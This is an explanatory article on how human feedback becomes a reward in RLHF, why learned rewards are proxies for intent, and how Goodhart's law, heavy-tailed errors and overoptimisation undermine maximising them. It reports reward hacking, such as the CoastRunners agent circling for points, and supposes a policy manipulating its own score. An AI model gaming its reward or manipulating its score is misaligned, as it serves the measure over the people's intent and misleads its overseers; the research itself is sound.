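# Inverse reward design and the risk of taking human feedback as a direct measure of intent

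## How human feedback becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does with a number, called the reward, and changing the system so that it earns more reward. Some tasks come with a reward, such as the points in a video game. For a chat assistant or a coding agent, people have to supply the reward by writing a scoring rule, rating answers, picking the better of two, or showing how to do the job. This feedback can be treated as a direct statement of what the person wants, in which case the system should simply score as high as it can. It can also be treated as evidence of what the person wants, which someone still has to interpret. Inverse reward design takes the second view, even of a reward that a designer has written by hand.

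### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "heater on whenever the room is below 70". The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room, which the thermostat cannot change, determines how each action changes the temperature.

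A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A trajectory is one run of states and actions. Suppose the room starts at 65°F, gains two degrees per step with the heater on and loses one with it off. The policy above then produces the temperatures 65, 67, 69, 71 and 70, which earn rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The total is 3, or about 2.2 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that never turns the heater on earns nothing. A learning thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and, over many runs, moves towards policies with a higher expected total.

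### Intent, true reward, proxy reward and feedback

The thermostat is simple enough to separate four things that are easy to run together.

- **Intent** is what the owner wants the thermostat to bring about, perhaps a comfortable room at a bearable cost, whether or not they have said so.
- The **true reward** is a function that would score every outcome exactly as the intent does. Nobody observes it. It is a modelling assumption, and some authors reject it.
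- The **proxy reward** is the number the system actually receives, here the rule about two degrees.
- **Feedback** is any human signal that goes into setting the proxy reward.

When a designer writes the reward by hand, it is both the feedback and the proxy reward. When the reward is learned, the feedback might be a thousand recorded choices between answers, and the proxy is the model fitted to those choices. Surveys of the field include notation for the gap between true and proxy reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write one function for what developers want and another for what training uses, and define the "proxy gap" as the first minus the second for each prompt and response.

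### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned one. Lambert cites a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the main early reference. In that work, people watched short clips of a system playing Atari games and chose the better clip. A reward predictor was trained on those choices while the system trained to maximise the predicted reward. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. It became widely known through InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and then ChatGPT.

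The decision process is simpler for a language model. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The episode usually ends there, so a trajectory is one prompt with one response, and the reward is a single score for the pair.

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet. They first fine-tune it on example answers, about 10,000 of them in the early recipe that Lambert describes, so that it replies to questions instead of extending them. The model then produces two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater says which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa,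 as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. Comparisons are popular because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

A comparison records which answer won and not by how much. To get from wins to scores, RLHF needs a feedback model, an assumption about how probable each choice is given the reward. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

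P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably people choose the better answer. The formula is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward).

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. With β = 1, the exponent is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer is 1/1.22, or about 82%. With β = 2, it rises to 95%. With β = 0, it is 50%, so the rater is choosing at random. Adding ten points to both rewards would leave these probabilities unchanged because the difference would still be 1.5. The rate at which raters agree therefore indicates the size of the gap in reward, from a small gap when they split almost evenly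 to a wide one when they are nearly unanimous.

The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that gives a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater picked the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if they picked the other, so choices the model gave a low probability change the scores most.

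Most reward models set β to 1. This makes no difference for a single pool of raters, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it is restrictive when raters differ. Liu and colleagues review work that gives each annotator a separate β, so that a careful annotator's choices count for more than a careless one's.

### Optimisation and the KL penalty

In the last step, the language model writes responses to a new set of prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the rater. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this step.

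Developers do not normally maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

expected reward − τ × KL(new policy ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The strength of the penalty is set by τ (tau). Many authors, including Lambert, call it β, but it is unrelated to the β that describes the rationality of raters. The penalty helps preserve the model's existing abilities and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

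Liu and colleagues derive an exact form for the best policy under this objective. It multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gave the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time and the Zuma answer 80%, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 as before. The optimal policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 53% of the time with τ = 1, 83% with τ = 0.5, and 25% with τ = 5. Without a penalty, it would always give that answer.

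Language models have too many possible responses for anyone to compute this directly, so algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approach it in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that raters choose according to a hidden reward.

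Companies seldom run these steps just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers update the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

When fitting the reward model, RLHF treats each human choice as noisy evidence about a hidden reward. Standard practice then takes the best estimate of that reward and, apart from adding a KL penalty, trains the policy as if the estimate were the reward itself.

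### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older line of work, starts from what people do instead of what they choose when asked. It takes the trajectories of an agent, often a person, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. If the owner of the room works the heater by hand, switching it on at 66°F and off at 70°F, then a reward for staying near 68°F makes that behaviour probable and a reward for staying near 60°F makes it very improbable. The Boltzmann model can be used here as it is in RLHF. It gives the probability of each action the person took under each candidate reward, and the candidates that make the observed actions likely gain support. Lambert notes that reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning pose the same problem at a high level but differ so much in implementation and focus that researchers often treat them as separate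 fields.

### Where rewards come from in 2026

Current language models train on rewards from several sources, often in the same run. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes all of these rewards, including those from automatic tests, as proxies for human intent. People make different choices in setting up each source.

Human ratings still matter wherever no program can check the answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference judgments and written rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in such domains. The developer decides who rates, on which prompts and under what instructions. Feedback can also come from ordinary users. The Qwen Team extracted training signals from what users of coding agents wrote and did, and reported gains on five internal benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

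**AI graders** replace the human rater with a language model, mainly because human annotation is expensive. An influential example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two responses, producing the same kind of comparisons as human raters do. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that the grader, rather than a person, prefers A. People still choose the grader and write its principles, and Liu and colleagues report that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor.

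**Written rubrics** break quality into criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, which applies to all prompts, from a rubric made for a particular prompt. A judge, usually another language model, scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is often a weighted sum of the scores. For example, a rubric for replying to a customer who wants a refund might give a weight of 0.5 to stating the right amount, 0.3 to answering every question and 0.2 to politeness. A polite reply that states the right amount but only half answers the questions scores 0.85, while a rude reply that gets everything else right scores 0.8. If the weights for answering every question and politeness change to 0.4 and 0.1, the polite reply scores 0.8 and the rude one 0.9, so whoever sets the weights decides which kind of reply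 the model is trained to write.

**Automatic checks** compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. The Qwen Team builds coding tasks from changes that developers made to real projects on GitHub. It splits each change into the fix and the accompanying tests, and accepts the tests only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The model then earns its reward by passing them. A rater's mood can't affect this reward, but people wrote the tests, which may leave out requirements that came from offline discussions or project conventions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length besides correctness, and must decide by how much.

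The most advanced developers have not published their full training recipes, so the best accounts come from open models. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a mixture for general conversation that combines fixed rules, reward models that output a score, language models that act as judges, and answers by human experts as examples of style. The developers optimised for correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks such as translation or role-play. Lambert describes another pattern, common by 2026, in which developers train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then train one final model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The final model inherits behaviour shaped by many different proxy rewards, including some that never scored it directly.

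## Why a learned reward is a proxy for intent

The case for calling a learned reward a proxy has four premises:

1. What people want can differ from what their feedback expresses.
2. Developers fit the reward model to the feedback, so even a perfect fit reproduces the judgements people expressed.
3. The feedback covers few situations, and many reward functions fit it equally well there.
4. Developers then use the reward in other situations.

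If these premises hold, a high score is evidence that a response serves someone's intent, but it does not define what serving that intent means. The score can be wrong about the answers that raters compared (premises 1 and 2). It can also be wrong about other answers, even if every rater expressed exactly what they wanted (premises 3 and 4). These are separate arguments for the same conclusion, so anyone who wants to treat the score as the definition of success has to refute both.

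### Whether people can want something other than what they choose

An economist might deny that a choice can misreport a preference. Under the strict form of revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, preferring A to B just means choosing A when B is available. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the theory's promise is that an observer can work out from choices both what a person prefers and how strongly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it mathematical support in the 1940s by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces today's preference-based methods to this tradition. The theory also has a moral appeal, because it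 stops developers from overruling raters by claiming to know what the raters really want.

RLHF can use the Boltzmann model without giving up the strict theory. In the example of the South African president, the model had raters choosing the answer with the lower reward 18% of the time. Those choices could be mistakes, or the raters' preferences could fluctuate. In random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, people always choose the option with the highest utility at that moment, but the utility itself varies. With a suitable distribution of fluctuations, these models give exactly the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model, so the formula is consistent with either explanation.

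The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the theory from the 1970s onwards. In one of his examples, from 1993, a dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices break a basic consistency condition, since adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing. The Boltzmann model cannot reproduce them, because it makes the relative odds of two options independent of what else is on offer. Her behaviour still makes sense, because she would like an apple but does not want to take the last one. A defender can repair the theory by listing "taking the last apple" as a separate option, but only someone who already knew about her manners would think to do so.

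False beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose a rater who has not followed the news thinks Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president and picks the answer that names him. After learning the truth, the rater would want to change the rating and would call the first choice a mistake, not a preference they used to have. Someone who reads preferences directly from choices can reasonably reply that the rater wanted the true answer all along and chose according to a false belief. But if so, a choice reveals a preference only in combination with the person's beliefs, and anyone interpreting the choice has to know or assume something about those beliefs.

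The best evidence of a gap between feedback and intent comes from people correcting themselves, because nobody else has to decide what they meant. *Distill* (2026) builds a method around such corrections, though for robot instructions rather than ratings. One instruction was for a robot to take medication to a doctor and then follow up with a nurse about lab results. Participants filtered traces of possible actions, clicked on the actions that mattered most to their intent and set priorities among them. In one version of the study, the researchers told participants the intended task beforehand to see whether the procedure led them to it.

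*Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, an HRI 2026 paper by Tiffany Horter, Andrew Markham, Niki Trigoni and Serena Booth, examines the choice between following a person's wording and following their intent. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that, under some circumstances, people prefer a machine to act on the intent behind their words over the literal preference they gave. In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, Horter gives the example of someone who tells a robot carrying heavy groceries to "just toss it wherever" but does not want them thrown at the wall. Horter also describes a system that uses a language model to spot likely errors and can check with the user. If asked to put the dishes in the dishwasher when some are clearly not dishwasher-safe, the robot could ask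 before acting.

The result holds only "under some circumstances", and it concerns instructions, so it doesn't estimate how often a rating departs from what the rater wants. It is still a problem for the strict theory, because people distinguish between what they said and what they meant, and sometimes want a machine to act on what they meant. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) makes a related theoretical point, showing that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. Feedback can also fall short of intent without any error. For example, the instruction "prepare an apple", used in *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026), doesn't specify whether to wash or cut the apple or where to put it.

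A more troubling objection comes from psychology. Work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, among others, suggests that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one. If a rater had no view about two essays before being asked to compare them, there was no earlier preference for the rating to misrepresent. This weakens the premise that ratings are a proxy for intent, since some ratings have no determinate intent behind them. But it doesn't justify treating the rating as final. If the answer depends on how the question is put, a different interface would have produced a different reward, and nothing in the data favours either one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by looking at the reasons and values from which people construct preferences, and argue that only these can predict which new cases a person would endorse.

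Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide that someone's stated preference is not their true one risks paternalism. They defend their reinterpretations by saying they make them only where long-running psychological experiments have found people choosing less rationally. This defence justifies fewer reinterpretations than "the developer knows best" would, but a rater who still stands by their choice after an explanation would have reason to object.

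### What a perfect fit reproduces

The loss function in the previous section increases the probability of the recorded choices, regardless of why the rater made them. Different reasons for a choice leave the same record. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) lists some of them: a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to steer the AI's future outputs.

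Horter and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of fitting. They paired a correct answer with a biased one for each of a set of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. They then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, fitted a reward model to these labels with β fixed at 1, and used it to train a language model. After this training, the model chose the correct answer less than 2% of the time on the larger of two datasets, down from 42.4%.

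The drop is steeper than the labels would suggest, as a quarter of them favoured the correct answer. A reward model that exactly fits this three-to-one split reproduces the raters' judgements faithfully, scoring the biased answer about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than the correct one. Training for the highest score then favours the biased answer every time, so the model almost always gives the answer that only a majority of raters preferred. Since the researchers made up the labels, the experiment is evidence about what fitting does to biased judgements, not about how biased real raters are.

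However, errors that raters make independently tend to cancel out, so a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons can be a better judge than any one of the people who made them. In the same experiment, a model trained on an even split of correct and biased labels was right 47.9% of the time, slightly more often than before training. Errors that raters share remain even when the model fits their comparisons perfectly.

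Horter and colleagues also showed that the same labels can yield a much better reward under a different feedback model. They had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspicious choices so that they counted for less. With the three-to-one labels, accuracy rose to 67.6%. For the 21 types of bias that the judging model identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than that of the model trained with a fixed β. For the four types where the judging model did little better than chance, the difference was at most one point. The improvement depended on an assumption about how people's judgements came about, which the researchers had to add because it was not in the labels.

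### Many rewards fit the same feedback

Now suppose that raters make no errors. The Ramaphosa answer was accurate and cautious, and the Zuma answer was neither. Let the reward add one weight if an answer is accurate and another if it is cautious, with β = 1. Any two weights that add up to 1.5 give the same 82% chance that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer. But the choice of weights determines whether a short correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong answer with careful caveats.

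| Weight on accuracy | Weight on caution | Chance of preferring the Ramaphosa answer | Chance of preferring the short correct answer to the cautious wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 82% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% |

Comparisons in which accuracy and caution go together would not separate these rewards, however many more were collected, but even one in which the more accurate answer is the less cautious one would start to separate them. Real feedback has thousands of features that might be correlated in this way, and nobody has a list of them.

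Demonstrations have the same weakness. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu point out that people showing a robot a task may under-emphasise some aspect of it because it is physically difficult or they have too much to attend to, and that the training may not include every relevant situation. The learned reward is then ambiguous about that aspect, and the robot can misbehave once deployed. The ambiguity has no limit if utility functions can take any form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that the person likes apples more. Another is a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases, which fits the behaviour perfectly but cannot be used to predict other choices.

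The language model underlying a reward model already has a great deal of information about qualities such as accuracy and caution, and it usually extends the raters' choices to new cases sensibly. RLHF would hardly have worked on unseen prompts otherwise. This is a good reason to trust learned rewards more than the mathematics alone would suggest. But the extension comes from the language model's earlier training, not from the raters, so a score in an unfamiliar case is a prediction of their judgement that no rater has confirmed.

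Developers use a learned reward in situations where people gave no feedback, because the purpose of a reward model is to avoid asking a person about every response. Even if the prompts stayed the same, training would change the responses. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. Companies collect new comparisons during training, which narrows the gap between the situations where people gave feedback and those where the reward is used, for as long as the collection continues.

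### If intent is not a reward function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption made so far, that a true reward exists and the learned one misses it. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward for each step depends only on the current state and action. Keeping a promise does not fit that form easily. Whether it is right to hand a friend £10 today may depend on a promise made last week, and the reward can reflect that promise only if an engineer has included it in the description of today's state.

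Careful engineering can fix that problem, but incommensurable values are harder to accommodate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equal. If they did regard them as equal, a small bonus attached to either one should settle the choice, and it may well not. A reward function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences of this kind.

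"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" objects most generally that preferences cannot capture what people care about. A preference records that one option ranks above another but omits the reasons, which involve concepts such as honesty, helpfulness or health. The paper proposes modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each concept, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may leave some options uncompared. The paper would align AI systems with standards that fit their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of with a user's preferences. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards.

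Spizzirri goes further, making three claims that are meant to reinforce one another. The first, from Hume, is that facts about what people chose never entail what ought to be chosen. The second, from Isaiah Berlin, is that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. The third is that an AI system changes the world for which people specified its values. At training time, "transparency" might mean giving clear explanations. Once a system can give clear explanations that do not reflect its actual processing, "transparency" could mean either clarity or accuracy, and the original specification does not distinguish between them. Spizzirri argues that each known remedy depends on something that another of the claims rules out. For example, developers can respond to plural values by keeping several objectives separate, but the system must eventually act, and picking one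 action requires either weighting the objectives or choosing arbitrarily. These problems take hold when developers stop revising the specification.

The claim about facts and values is the least convincing of these as an objection to learning from feedback. Choices can be good evidence about what someone wants without entailing it, if an assumption connects the two, and a feedback model is such an assumption. Spizzirri answers that the assumption is itself a value judgement disguised as a modelling choice. That seems right, but an assumption that someone has written down can at least be criticised. Spizzirri also allows that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded, monitored tools, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Controlling a thermostat to balance comfort against cost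 is probably one of those tasks.

If these critics are right, the conclusion of the four premises becomes stronger, because every reward is then a proxy, even one that developers fitted to unlimited and flawless feedback. But developers can no longer generally measure how far a reward falls short. The "proxy gap" of Wang and colleagues is undefined if there is no true reward to subtract the proxy from. Their definition of misspecification, a proxy that fails to preserve the true order of preference, needs less change. Someone who cannot rank the two countries can still be certain that either is better than a country with neither freedom nor security. A reward that reverses that ranking is wrong, whether or not the rest of the person's values fit on a scale.

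### If reward does not set the goal

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to a different assumption, that a reward sets a system's goal. In the usual training algorithms, the reward is a number that determines how a network's parameters change after the network acts. Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are likely to be about rubbish, grabbing and bins. Even if the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it has no automatic reason to want the button pressed, because training strengthened its tendencies to deal with rubbish, not a desire for presses.

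On this view, whether a reward matches intent is a poor predictor of what a system will do. A robot trained on a flawed reward could still behave well if it never tried the behaviour that the flaw would have encouraged. A robot could also learn the wrong aim from a flawless reward. For example, if all the rubbish during training were in the kitchen, a robot that learned to clear up rubbish would earn the same rewards as one that learned to clear up kitchens.

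The objection is weaker when software generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, because that system does select for the score. The objection also doesn't change the effect of training. If raters tend to choose flattering answers, training on their choices will strengthen flattery, whether or not the model represents reward. Turner's reasoning shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but a model with enough information about its own training might still learn it, and researchers would have to test whether it does.

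This objection does not affect the four premises, because they concern what we can learn about a response from its score, while Turner's subject is what training on scores does to a system. The objection does show that "this system will pursue the proxy" does not follow from "this reward is a proxy", an inference people often make without noticing. It also adds a problem that better feedback cannot solve. Even a developer who gave the robot a perfect reward would still have to find out what it does with rubbish in the bedroom.

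## Goodhart's law and how maximising a measure breaks it

A proxy reward can rank most answers correctly and still be bad to maximise. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in a 1997 article on audits in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

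Neither wording explains why the measure fails or how much harm results. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which increasing the measure further does not help achieve the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Someone maximising a reward needs to know which form to expect, and that depends on how the proxy differs from the goal.

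### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a measure of it. The regulator keeps only the states of the world where the measure is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the measure and the goal collapse. For a learned reward, the regulator is the developer, the measure is the reward model's score and the goal is the true reward. The paper describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

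Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. A reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons makes random errors, so the answer with the highest score was probably scored too high. Only an exact measure avoids this.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship people observed between a measure and the goal in ordinary cases no longer holds at extreme values of the measure. Their model of the relationship may have been too simple, or a different process may operate outside the range they observed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a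 high score would also finish the race. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

The game's makers wrote that reward by hand, but a learned reward can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where it helps.

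In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' test scores raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. The same can happen with answer length. Informativeness can make answers both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training that adds words without adding information then raises the score without improving quality. Unlike in the extremal case, the padded answers need not be longer than those in the training data.

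In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. Suppose developers fit a shopping assistant's reward model to users' votes, and a company that learns this pays people to upvote answers that recommend its products. The votes then partly measure the company's spending. The trained policy could also be the adversary if it had its own aims and manipulated its score to serve them. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to systems that could.

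*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this classification, objects that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair for the simplest model, because the regularity still holds there. A higher score still predicts a better answer, though not one as good as the score suggests.

### The best of 1,000

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a prompt, and software returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Let the true reward of each answer be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the proxy reward be the true reward plus an independent error with the same distribution.

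The variances add up, so proxy rewards have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, which makes the expected proxy reward of the winning answer 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. To find its expected true reward, multiply by the share of the variance that comes from the true reward:

expected true reward = proxy reward × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

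Here the share is one half, so the expected true reward is about 2.29. The other half of the apparent gain is error. The search was still worthwhile, since a random answer has an expected true reward of zero and selecting with a perfect proxy would have given only 3.24.

Decision analysts call this kind of shortfall the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. The errors in the example average zero, so someone who chose an answer before seeing any scores would have no reason to expect its score to be too high. The shortfall comes from choosing the highest of many estimates, even if each is unbiased.

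The standard remedy is to use Bayes' rule to calculate the expected true reward given each score, as the formula above does. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat. But in the example the remedy only halves every score, which corrects the developer's expectations but leaves the same answer with the highest score.

The formula does improve the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. If a familiar kind of answer scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unusual one scores 4 with an error variance of 3, their expected true rewards are 2.4 and 1, so the familiar answer is the better choice despite its lower score. But a developer has to know how large the errors are for each kind of answer, which is hardest to find out for answers unlike any that people rated.

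### When errors have heavy tails

The size of a typical error is not enough to know, either. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Keep everything in the example the same, including the error's variance of 1, but draw the errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). The expected results for the winning answer become:

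| Answers to choose from | Proxy reward, normal errors | True reward, normal errors | Proxy reward, heavy-tailed errors | True reward, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 81 | 0.06 |

A wider search finds better answers if the measure's errors are normally distributed, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, it finds answers that have much higher scores and are barely better than random ones.

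This happens because an answer can reach a proxy reward of 8 in different ways, such as a true reward of 4 with an error of 4, or a true reward of 0 with an error of 8. With normal errors, the even split is about nine million times as likely, because one extremely large value is much rarer than two fairly large ones. With the heavy-tailed errors, the answer with no true reward is about 200 times as likely as the even split. Someone who knew this distribution would prefer a score of 4, which implies an expected true reward of about 1.3, to a score of 10, which implies about 0.4.

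In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about proxy rewards whose error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If we keep only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, their expected true reward falls back to the average for all outcomes as the threshold rises. In the limit, optimising the proxy is no better than not optimising at all, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

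They also show that the KL penalty does not rule this out. In the heavy-tailed example, about one in five million of the starting model's answers has a proxy reward above 100, and these answers score about 150 on average. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average proxy reward by 1.5 at a KL divergence of about 0.10. A policy that instead gives answers scoring above 10,000, but only 0.01% of the time, gains the same 1.5 at a divergence of about 0.002. Giving still higher-scoring answers, still more rarely, can keep the gain at 1.5 while bringing the divergence as close to zero as we like, and the average true reward hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.002 could raise the average proxy reward by at most 0.09.

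The penalty fails here because it depends on how far the policy's probabilities move, and a tiny movement towards a sufficiently overrated answer can add more reward than the penalty takes away. The proof shows that policies which exploit this exist, though training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which could still produce real improvement. Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new error. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses, which are common in finance.

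If the error and the true reward are instead light-tailed and independent, and the true reward is unbounded, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the expected true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a chat model, and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A policy that used the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

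That left a puzzle, because Gao and colleagues had already seen the true reward fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, true rewards have a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for answers with a true reward below −1 or above 1, but for the mediocre answers in between it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every level of true reward and have light tails. But the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors, and the expected true reward again returns to zero. So a developer who has checked that a reward model is unbiased and rarely makes extreme errors still needs to know which answers it gets wrong.

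### Measuring overoptimisation

The experiment by Gao and colleagues set the pattern for later measurements. They needed far more labels than they could afford from human raters, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of n answers, and scored the results with the gold model.

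The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model, its data and the optimisation method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is lost at four times the peak's divergence. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

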